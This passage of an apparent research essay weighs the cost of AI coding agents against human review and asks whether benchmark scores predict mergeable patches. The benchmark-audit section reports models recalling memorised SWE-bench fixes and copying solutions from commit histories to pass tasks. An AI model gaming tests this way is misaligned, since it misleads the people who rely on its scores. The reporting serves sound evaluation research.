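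The main weakness of the experiment is that the models received the results of the benchmark's own tests between attempts, and stopped once they passed. A developer with a new bug report usually has no such tests, and Liufu and colleagues leave other checks to future work. The comparison probably also overstates FC-SWE's advantage. All three models received feedback when they retried, but only the FC-SWE model had learned to use it. On second attempts at issues it had failed, the GRPO model solved 15.7% with the feedback and 18.6% when it started again without it. It might therefore have reached the targets with fewer tokens without the feedback.

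### What the price studies hold fixed

Estimates of how fast prices fall range from a few-fold to several hundred-fold a year, largely because the studies measure different things. Epoch AI found that the price per token of models reaching a fixed level of performance fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Price per token leaves out how many tokens a model uses, and Epoch AI now considers this trend imperfect evidence, partly because it doesn't account for reasoning models. Benchmark scores may also overstate what the cheap models can do, for example if their training data contained the questions.

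Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, counted the tokens as well. They multiplied the number each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price available at the time, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025, and fitted this equation:

log(benchmark cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit of a score *y* is ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where further changes are harder. The coefficient β₂ is the rate at which cost changes when the score stays the same. With natural logarithms and time in years, a tenfold annual fall in cost corresponds to a β₂ of about −2.3.

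The cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell roughly five- to tenfold a year among models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. Across all models, the fall was smaller by almost a factor of two. The estimate for coding is much less certain than those for science and mathematics because it is based on only 21 price points from 19 models on SWE-bench Verified.

Over the same period, the cost of running frontier models on the benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, about half of the progress coincided with higher spending on inference. Spending mattered much less on SWE-bench Verified, which fits the earlier evidence that Ord's account describes coding less well than some other fields.

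*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimates the price of a completed task, the measure closest to what a buyer pays. It multiplies each model's posted price by the output tokens the model uses on a fixed set of tests, then adjusts statistically for quality. The central estimate from April 2025 onwards is a rise, but the interval runs from a fall of around half each year to more than a doubling. The estimate from September 2025 onwards is a steeper rise, but its interval also includes a fall. All twelve of the study's per-task intervals include zero change, so it cannot establish whether the price of a completed task is rising or falling. One reason is that the study applies many token counts from August 2026 to earlier months.

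An invented example shows how these findings can fit together:

| Model | Score | Tokens per task | Price per million tokens | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model, first year | 60% | 100,000 | $10.00 | $1.00 |
| Cheap model, second year | 60% | 200,000 | $0.50 | $0.10 |
| Frontier model, second year | 80% | 500,000 | $10.00 | $5.00 |

For models that score 60%, the price per token has fallen twentyfold and the cost per task tenfold, while the cost of using the best model has risen fivefold. A quality-adjusted index across models could rise or fall, depending on which models it includes and how it values the extra 20 points.

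Ord and Epoch AI could therefore both be right. Suppose the cost ratio at which agents first manage new tasks grows *r*-fold a year, and the price of each task then falls *f*-fold a year. The wait before new tasks become affordable then lengthens by ln *r*/ln *f* years every year, and the range of affordable tasks advances at ln *f*/(ln *f* + ln *r*) of the frontier's speed. If *r* is 2 and *f* is 5, the wait grows by about five months a year, so practical use falls further behind the frontier, as Ord expects, but the range of affordable tasks still advances at 70% of the frontier's speed. If *r* is 1, the wait doesn't lengthen. The flat ratio estimated from METR's run data suggests that ordinary software work is close to that case.

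### What an issue costs in 2026

For routine repository work, cheap models have already made inference a very small expense. Guo and colleagues ran three of them in the same simple harness, mini-SWE-agent, on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and all 113 tasks in DeepSWE. These are the results without the learned rules:

| Model | SWE-bench Pro, cost per issue | Solved | DeepSWE, cost per issue | Solved | DeepSWE, cost per solved issue |
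|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.133 | 51.5% | $0.150 | 46.0% | $0.33 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.089 | 50.5% | $0.390 | 44.2% | $0.88 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | $0.034 | 41.5% | $0.128 | 11.5% | $1.11 |

At Ord's rate of $120 an hour, 33 cents pays for ten seconds of human work. The last column shows the cost per success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the share of tasks solved. Xiaomi's MiMo is the cheapest model per attempt on DeepSWE but the most expensive per success, because it fails so often.

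List prices explain much of the difference from frontier models. Guo and colleagues list DeepSeek V4 Flash's off-peak prices per million tokens as $0.15 for new input, $0.003 for cached input and $0.60 for output. At those prices, the 40-step run from the first section would cost about three cents, compared with $1.21 on Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.6 Luna costs $0.20 per million tokens for new input, $0.25 for cache writes, $0.02 for cached input and $1.20 for output, so the same run would cost about eight cents.

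Measured costs can be just as low. In *RealSWE* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 43 steps and $0.03 per task while solving 54% of 381 tasks. But the same model cost $1.38 per task and solved 47% in *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), where agents must find bugs by using interactive software. So an agent's cost depends heavily on the kind of work and the setup, as well as the model.

Other studies report higher averages. With mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Pro, *SWE-Doctor* (2026) reports $0.52 per issue, about six times the average in Guo and colleagues' tests, but the two studies used different models, so the gap doesn't measure a fall in prices. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) reports an average of $1.59 per task across several agents and models. The agents solved only 31.5% of tasks, so the cost per solved issue was about $5.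 The best combination, Kimi K3 in the OpenCode harness, solved 49.7% at a below-average cost.

Buyers can also combine cheap and expensive models. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) studies how to route work between small and large models without losing accuracy. If a model that costs $0.15 per attempt solves 46% of issues and the rest go to one that costs $1.25 per attempt, the average cost is about $0.83 per issue, a third less than using the expensive model for everything. This assumes the buyer can recognise the failures at no cost.

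Any company can host an open-weight model, and competition between hosts pushes the price towards the cost of serving it. The wait for a competitively priced equivalent of a new closed model therefore depends on how far open models lag behind. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put that lag at four months in June 2026, slightly longer than in October 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026. A buyer who can wait half a year may avoid most of the extra cost of buying early, although an open model that matches the older closed model on an index may not match it on a particular repository.

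### Whether the supply of inference can keep up

Falling costs per unit of capability don't guarantee falling prices if demand grows faster than the supply of chips. In its analysis of a possible compute crunch, Epoch AI estimated how many output tokens per second the main Nvidia chips installed by the end of 2025 could produce with a model like Kimi K2.6. The answer depends strongly on the length of the prompt:

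| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per second, worldwide |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

Long prompts are expensive because the system stores intermediate results for each user's history and rereads them for every new token. For Kimi K2.6, these results take up about 265 megabytes of memory per user at 8,000 tokens and would take up around 4 gigabytes at 128,000. Coding agents build up long histories, so a memory shortage would affect them early.

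Epoch AI estimated that software engineers could demand between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second if every engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. With the longest prompts, that demand would be hard to meet using the available chips. Epoch AI expected the capacity to serve a model of fixed size to grow 3.4-fold a year, while rough indicators suggested that demand was growing about tenfold. It concluded that tokens from large models would probably become more expensive, and that everyday users would move to smaller models.

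Better algorithms, which the 3.4-fold figure does not include, could close much of the gap between supply and demand. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a threefold annual fall in cost to algorithmic progress, after removing the effects of hardware and competition. Multiplying the two figures gives roughly tenfold growth in the supply of a given capability, about the same as the growth in demand. Demand and algorithmic progress are both uncertain, so the match is partly luck, but it suggests that the price of an existing capability could keep falling during a shortage of frontier inference.

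Capacity has since grown faster than that forecast predicted. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that agentic inference capacity had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing capacity. The larger figure comes from an index that also includes memory and communication between chips, which matter more for agents than raw arithmetic does. It is less than half the tenfold growth in demand estimated in May. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand for AI chips as outstripping supply in November.

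Frontier list prices are consistent with a shortage. Kimi K2.6 cost $4 per million output tokens in May, and GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much, or $30. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at $40 in November. The increase may reflect a stronger model rather than scarcity, but buyers who always want the newest model have not seen its token price fall.

Memory is likely to remain the tightest constraint. An earlier entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging as the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts high-bandwidth memory at 63% of AI chip component costs, up from 52% in early 2024. SemiAnalysis explains that long conversations force providers to find efficient ways to move stored history from this memory to slower, cheaper kinds.

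Epoch AI also estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier agents at once. That would be one to six agents for each of the world's roughly 30 million software engineers, if nobody else used any. The same memory could run billions of agents on efficient open models. A memory shortage would therefore limit companies' use of the best models long before it limited their use of efficient open ones.

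### Whether the cheap price is a real one

Prices might also rise if providers are now selling below cost, but there is little public evidence on whether they are. Epoch AI guesses that, excluding training costs, OpenAI earns a gross margin of about 50% on its GPT models and Moonshot sells Kimi K2.6 close to cost. If the guess is right, current prices don't depend on subsidised inference, but competition could at most halve OpenAI's prices by cutting margins, and could hardly lower Moonshot's.

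An earlier analysis by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues centers on this distinction. Competition stops lowering prices once they reach the cost of serving the model, but technical progress can keep reducing that cost. The threefold annual gain from algorithms is therefore a more cautious basis for a forecast than the full five- to tenfold annual fall in prices, although better chips should add to it. At threefold a year, the $480 job would take nearly eight months to fall below the ceiling, instead of four or five.

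Prices may also fall more slowly as a capability gets older. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching the highest range of scores on GPQA-Diamond fell 31-fold a year, but the cost of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. Epoch AI's example of a $50,000 job that costs $500 two years later assumes the early rate continues.

More seriously, a cheap model may not be able to do the same work as an expensive one with the same score. Epoch AI expects models below some size to lack strong general agentic ability however developers train them. It also considers heavily distilled models more brittle, and warns that part of the measured fall in prices may be due to these models doing disproportionately well on benchmarks. MiMo seems to be an example, since it solved 41.5% of the tasks on SWE-bench Pro but only 11.5% on DeepSWE, where the tasks were new and longer. DeepSeek V4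 Flash cost about the same as MiMo on DeepSWE, but its score dropped only from 51.5% on SWE-bench Pro to 46.0% on DeepSWE, so cheap models don't always have this weakness.

How well cheap settings work can also depend on how well the task is described. When *RealSWE* replaced benchmark problem statements with the kind of requests users actually write, DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate fell by eight points and MiMo's by five. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Kimi K3 solved one Astropy issue from the raw text 47% of the time at low reasoning effort and 99% at higher effort. With ten more structured descriptions of the same issue, it succeeded almost every time at low effort.

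Even the stronger cheap models are inconsistent. Guo and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Flash four times on every DeepSWE task, again without the learned rules. It solved 78% of the tasks at least once but only 18% all four times. Four runs cost about 60 cents, which almost any buyer could afford, but someone still has to work out which patches, if any, are correct.

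## The view that review, not inference, sets the limit

If an engineer spends fifteen minutes working out which of DeepSeek V4 Flash's four patches is right, that costs $30 at Ord's hourly rate, about fifty times as much as the runs. On this view, human time already costs more than inference in most software work. Somebody has to decide what to build, explain it to the agent, check the result and maintain the code, and cheaper tokens do little to shorten those jobs.

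### How much free drafting could save

Let *s* be the share of delivery time that goes into drafting a change, and suppose agents make drafting *k* times faster. If everything else takes as long as before, delivery takes (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k* of its original time. As *k* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, so the whole process can become at most

1/(1 − *s*)

times faster. If drafting takes 30% of the time, the limit is 1/0.7, or 1.43. Drafting that is ten times faster already gives a speed-up of 1.37, so making it instant and free would add very little. Computer scientists know this rule as Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster.

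The rest of the work may also take longer, for instance because the reviewer didn't write the code and has more of it to read. If the other 70% of the work took 43% longer, even instant drafting would save no time. But *s* can also grow. If agents took over half of the specifying, checking and maintaining as well, the limit would rise from 1.43 to 2.86. So the argument depends on how much of the work agents can take over, which the formula doesn't determine.

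### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tries to measure where the gains disappear. It uses data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and compares each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer who was active in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, supervised agents work alongside the developer, and autonomous agents complete a task alone and open a pull request.

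| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not estimated |

The columns add up to the study's headline figures, a rise of about 180% in commits and 30% in releases. This comparison exaggerates the gap a little, because only the commits figure includes autonomous agents. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that these agents cannot release software directly. Without them, commits rise by about 145%, still far more than releases.

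Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with new effort. If the previous stage produces *A* times as much and effort at the next stage stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

[*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

Here *θ* measures how strongly a stage depends on the previous stage's output, and *σ* measures how easily that output can replace effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are *θ* = 0.75 and *σ* = 0.25, which give *ρ* = −3. With those values, even unlimited code would raise output at the next stage by only 59%. After the five steps from lines of code to releases, the gain is about 9%.

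Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, about twice that limit. This fits Demirer and colleagues' explanation that agents also help at later stages. They expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as agents take over more of those stages. They call the model highly stylised, and it assumes that *θ* and *σ* are the same at every stage.

The number of releases is also an imperfect measure of finished work. One release can contain more improvements than another, the estimate only covers developers who had published releases before they adopted the tool, and the adoption data end in December 2025. But app stores show a similar pattern. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 on Apple's, Google's and Chrome's stores, while total use of new apps in their first three months has not. Either the extra apps are poor or users haven't found them yet, and the data can't show which. Neither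 the app store data nor the GitHub data cover software that companies write for their own use.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

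The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the 21.2 a month in early 2025. Part of that increase reflects company-wide trends that may have had causes other than AI. In their main estimate, which compares developers with their own earlier output and with coworkers in the same month, He and colleagues found that AI increased output 1.46 times. The size of the effect remains uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it.

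The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and bug fixes and new features increased faster than pull requests as a whole. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older repositories the increase was only 12%, which was not statistically significant.

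A gain of 1.46 times slightly exceeds the limit for a team that spends 30% of its time drafting. That is possible because the company also changed how it reviewed code. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company's response was to let software do much of the reviewing:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
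|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one human | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a human who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

Changes that still received a careful human review took longer to finish. Before the surge, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company therefore kept up by sending fewer changes to careful reviewers, who were no faster than before.

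Human review may be declining elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, across 224 organisations with AI projects on GitHub, human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code over time, whether or not AI had helped write the code. Pull requests with traces of AI use were typically less likely to receive a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight. Differences between contributors may therefore explain the gap better than AI use does.

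### What trials and model changes show

METR's randomised trial of early 2025 is the best-known evidence that AI can slow developers. Sixteen experienced open-source developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers expected it to save time. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told Fortune that most participants spent a lot of time cleaning up generated code to fit their project. This supports the view that drafting is the easy part, but the tools have changed so much since then that the result is mainly of historical interest.

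METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten people from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable, and probably too pessimistic about AI, for several reasons:

- Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI.
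- Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand, which were probably the tasks where AI helped most.
- METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part.
- Some developers ran several agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, so they struggled to report how long a task had taken.

METR thinks that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates speed-ups of 5% to 25%, depending on the tasks and developers. Self-reports tend to be higher. An O'Reilly article arguing that coding was never the bottleneck cites a survey in which Anthropic's engineers put their productivity gain at 50%, but METR has found that such self-reports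 can be quite unreliable.

If drafting no longer limits output, a better model should make little difference to the number of changes developers complete. A US export control directive cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026, which made it possible to test this. Most users switched to Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 Fable users with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable. Access to Fable raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (interval −1.4 to +4.3). In a separate comparison of six other model upgrades, developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests a week (interval −4.9% to +10.2%).

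These results fit the idea that something other than model quality limits output, but a queue for human review can't be the explanation here. In a sample of about 2,000 pull requests, 95% were merged by their own author and 90% had no approval from anyone else. Developers already merged well over 90% of their pull requests within a week, so the merge rate had little room to rise. Counting merges also misses any gain from attempting harder tasks. Demirer and colleagues saw commits rise sharply among early users of Claude Code after Opus 4.5 came out, so better models may still increase the amount of code people write.

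### The load on open-source maintainers

Open-source maintainers can't control how much work strangers send them. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, often writes about this problem. In 2025 he complained that the project was receiving large numbers of worthless security reports written with AI. Each could take hours to investigate, and he had not yet seen a valid one.

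OSnews reported that the curl project responded by requiring anyone who submitted a security report to say whether they had used AI, and that the team would immediately ban people who sent in what it considered "AI slop". According to Open Source Security (2025), curl's rule for pull requests focuses on code quality. In February 2026 the project also closed its bug bounty, which had paid people to find security flaws.

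The reports then got much better, but the workload kept growing. Stenberg writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that worthless reports stopped being a problem in March 2026, although almost every report now involves some use of AI. By May, the project was getting more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg, quoted in Willison (2026), says the reports are better than ever and that he is working more than he ever has. A heise comment piece says other maintainers have similar complaints.

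A valid security report leaves the maintainer with a flaw to fix, while a pull request at least includes a proposed solution. But both now take little effort to produce, and the project still has to check each one. Filters and bans help against bad submissions, but not when most submissions deserve attention.

### Letting agents do the checking

Agents can also review and test code, but this saves human time only if a team lets the AI's approval replace a person's, as He and colleagues' company did for many changes. At curl, AI reviewers often find another problem or two in a complicated change after the humans have no more objections. This raises quality but doesn't save human time, because the humans still do their own review first.

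Automated review also uses tokens. *Tokenomics* (Salim and Khatoonabadi, 2026) measured token use in ChatDev, a system in which agents play the roles of staff at a software company. Across 30 small programs written with GPT-5, the code review stage took 59.4% of the tokens on average, compared with 8.6% for writing the first version. The review stage includes rewriting the code in response to comments, so 59.4% overstates the share used for checking alone. ChatDev also starts each program from scratch, while most coding agents work on existing projects.

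Even so, agents would probably be much cheaper reviewers than people. In the ChatDev figures, review cost about seven times as much as the first draft. At that ratio, a $1.50 run would cost $12 including review, still well below the $30 of human review in the earlier example. Whether a team can trust the result is a harder question than cost.

The evidence on quality is mildly reassuring. At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. After adjusting for how busy developers were, the researchers found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%. But a change can make code harder to maintain and never be undone, and a team that examines less of its code may notice fewer faults. He and colleagues conclude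 only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

*From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) also found no broad decline in code quality after open-source projects adopted AI. But average monthly commits in those projects fell from 19.2 to 7.7, so the study doesn't show what happens to quality when the amount of new code increases sharply.

Another reply is that the speed-up formula covers only work people were already doing. Many projects have small bugs and outdated dependencies that nobody fixes because the work isn't worth an engineer's time. Suppose a fix is worth $50 to the company but would cost $120 to do by hand. If an agent has a 50% chance of success, the expected benefit of an attempt is $25. If the run costs $1.50, the attempt is worthwhile when review costs $10 but not when it costs $30. Cheap agents can therefore make more work worth doing, but mainly where the results are quick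 to check.

The data from He and colleagues are consistent with this but don't confirm it. At the level of AI use in April 2026, there were 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests per developer as before, and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. Some of these fixes may have cleared an old backlog, and others may have repaired faults in new AI-written code. Without the company's issue tracker, the researchers couldn't tell which. Routine maintenance grew at about the same rate as everything else.

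### Cost per merged change

Cost per merged change puts inference and review into one figure. It rearranges the earlier break-even condition, dividing the cost of a run and its review by the chance that the reviewer accepts the result:

(*c* + *v*)/*p*.

If an agent's run costs $1.50, reviewing its change costs $30, and half of the changes are merged, each merged change costs $63. Free inference would lower that to $60, while halving review time would lower it to $33.

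Inference may not stay such a small part of the total. At He and colleagues' company, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The April figure works out to about $23 per merged pull request, compared with less than $2 in July. The July figures leave out Cursor, another AI tool that the company later dropped, so the true increase was smaller. At Ord's rate, $23 pays for about eleven minutes of an engineer's time. Another tenfold increase would raise that to nearly two hours, and inference could then cost more than review.

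The average also doesn't show the cost of the extra output. If AI raised output 1.46-fold, it accounted for about 14 of the 44 pull requests that each developer opened in April. On that estimate, the company spent roughly $60 on Claude Code for each additional pull request, not counting the cost of review. That may still be a good deal, since $856 per developer is less than 5% of the monthly cost of a full-time engineer at $120 an hour.

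Cost per merged change leaves out the time spent specifying the work, the cost of later faults and the value of the change itself. It can also improve for bad reasons. If the team in the example stopped reviewing and merged everything, its cost per merged change would fall from $63 to $1.50, even though a reviewer would have rejected half of the changes.

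## Whether test scores show pull requests that maintainers would merge

The rule for when to try an agent first depends on *p*, the chance that a reviewer accepts its change. Published scores instead measure how often a patch passes a benchmark's tests. A buyer who treats a score of 70% as a *p* of 0.7 will give agents unprofitable work if reviewers would reject many of the patches that pass.

### How an issue becomes a test

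SWE-bench, released in October 2023, set the pattern for most later benchmarks of this kind. As Jiang and colleagues describe, its makers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects and used rules to remove the unsuitable ones. They then ran each project's tests before and after every remaining change, and kept the changes that consistently altered the results. This left 2,294 tasks, each with four parts:

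1. The text of a real issue that the developers later resolved.
2. The repository as it stood just before the fix.
3. Tests that fail on the old code and pass once the developers' own fix is in place. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* calls these "fail-to-pass" tests.
4. "Pass-to-pass" tests, which pass both before and after the fix and show whether a patch has broken something else.

The agent gets the issue and the old repository but not the tests. It solves the task only if its patch passes all of them.

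One task comes from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. Its function nthroot_mod takes three numbers, *a*, *n* and *p*, and looks for values of *x* such that *xⁿ* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. A user reported that the function misses the root 0 whenever *p* divides *a* exactly. In the user's example, *a* is 17 × 17, *n* is 5 and *p* is 17. Both 0⁵ and 17 × 17 leave no remainder when divided by 17, so 0 is a root. An agent can reproduce the bug with one line of code, find the function and add the missing case.

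That patch does what the user asked for but fails the benchmark's tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the developers' pull request fixed three issues, but the benchmark gives the agent only one of them. The pull request also made the function work when *p* is not prime, which the issue doesn't mention. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the reported bug but failed the tests for the other two issues.

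### Rising scores and two audits

When SWE-bench came out, the best model solved 1.96% of its issues. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewing each one, and published the 500 soundest as SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 the best score on this subset was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier.

OpenAI then examined 138 of the 500 tasks, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

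- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details of the implementation that the issue left open. One set of tests for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, imports a function called get_annotation. The issue never mentions that name, so a valid solution that uses another name crashes the tests.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the issue didn't describe, as in the SymPy task.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other problems.

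The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the benchmark. But it amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If those tasks were impossible and all the others were sound, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, and the best models were already within three points of that.

Some models also scored higher than they should have. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One task, from the web framework Django, had tests that required a parameter called edit_only, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

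To find out how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix or exact details of the issue for some tasks. Gemini did this when given only a task's ID number. GPT-5 could see the solutions and might have given hints, although OpenAI used another model to check the most serious cases for this. The results show that all three models had been trained on some of the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks.

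SWE-bench Pro lost its value faster. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the company's recommendation of the benchmark. Software agents supervised by a researcher had judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and a panel of five engineers per task had judged 34.1% broken. Another audit of the full set, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

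Some of these flaws raise scores instead of lowering them, because weak tests let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers judged this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. Weak tests alone don't explain the top score of 80.3%. If 34.1% of tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would score 65.9%, so the top model must have gained at least 14 points from broken ones. At least five of those points came from tasks with a different main fault, such as a prompt that omits what the tests require. The model may have guessed the developers' intentions from the surrounding code, or it may have already known the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

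### Newer benchmarks

DeepSWE, on which Guo and colleagues tested cheap models, avoids several of these problems. According to Epoch AI, its makers at Datacurve wrote 113 new tasks for 91 open-source repositories and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so models are less likely to have seen them. Agents work without internet access. Each task has a hand-written program that checks how the finished software behaves, whatever names or structure the agent chose. FrontierSWE has longer tasks. Its second version, from September 2026, has 34 tasks with a budget of up to 20 hours each, such as rewriting the version-control program git in another programming language. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, agents earn between 0 and 100% on each task, so partial work counts.

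Companies have also begun to build tests from code that the public can't see, with very different results. In September 2026, Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* presented ten tasks from private company codebases, such as billing changes and customer migrations. (Real-SWE is not the RealSWE benchmark discussed earlier.) Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, at 38.8%. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes a test built from 65 pull requests that the data company's own engineers had merged. An agent running Claude Opus 5 solved 62 of them at least once in three attempts.

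Private code alone therefore doesn't explain the low scores on Real-SWE. Snowflake generously counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, and its agents could use instructions that the company keeps for them in the repository. The people who wrote the changes also checked the tasks. Both companies have a product or a benchmark to promote, and ten tasks are very few. Still, Snowflake's result suggests that agents can do well on private code when the task is clearly described. Agents succeeded in 55% of attempts at changes that involved both Java and C++, compared with 80% for Java alone.

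All of these tests check what the software does. A maintainer also has to read and change the code later, and may reject a working patch because it is hard to read, lacks documentation or ignores the project's conventions.

### Patches that pass and still need work

METR first measured this gap in August 2025, when it was trying to understand why AI had slowed down the developers in its productivity trial. In METR's *Research Update*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two of the trial's projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library, and three from hypothesis, a testing tool for Python. The original developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, and averaged 1.3 hours.

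The agent's patches passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 points. METR's staff then examined 15 patches by hand and judged that none could be merged as it was. The four that had passed the tests all lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of them had missing or substandard documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, and two had other quality problems. One didn't correctly implement the main functionality. The other problems were about as common in patches that passed the tests as in those that failed.

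The patches still had some value. METR estimated that a human would need 42 minutes on average to make one mergeable. For patches that had already passed the tests, the estimate was 26 minutes, about a third of the time the whole job had taken. The break-even rule treats a rejected patch as worthless, so it would understate the value of these attempts. The estimates are rough, and METR's staff made them without help from the original developers. Both projects also have unusually strict standards, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now several generations old.

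### What maintainers decided

In a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models released between June 2024 and September 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed them on GitHub without knowing who or what had written them. They either accepted a patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason.

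Reviewers don't always agree on what counts as good code, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model whose patches maintainers accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

The maintainers' adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test scores, and they would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The five models passed the tests in 265 of 475 attempts, or 56%. The unadjusted gap was 35 points, so the maintainers would have merged about 21% of all attempts, or 31% after the adjustment. In the running example of a $120 task with $30 of review, the agent is worth trying at a *p* of 0.56 if a run costs less than $37. At a *p* of 0.31, the limit falls to about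 $7.

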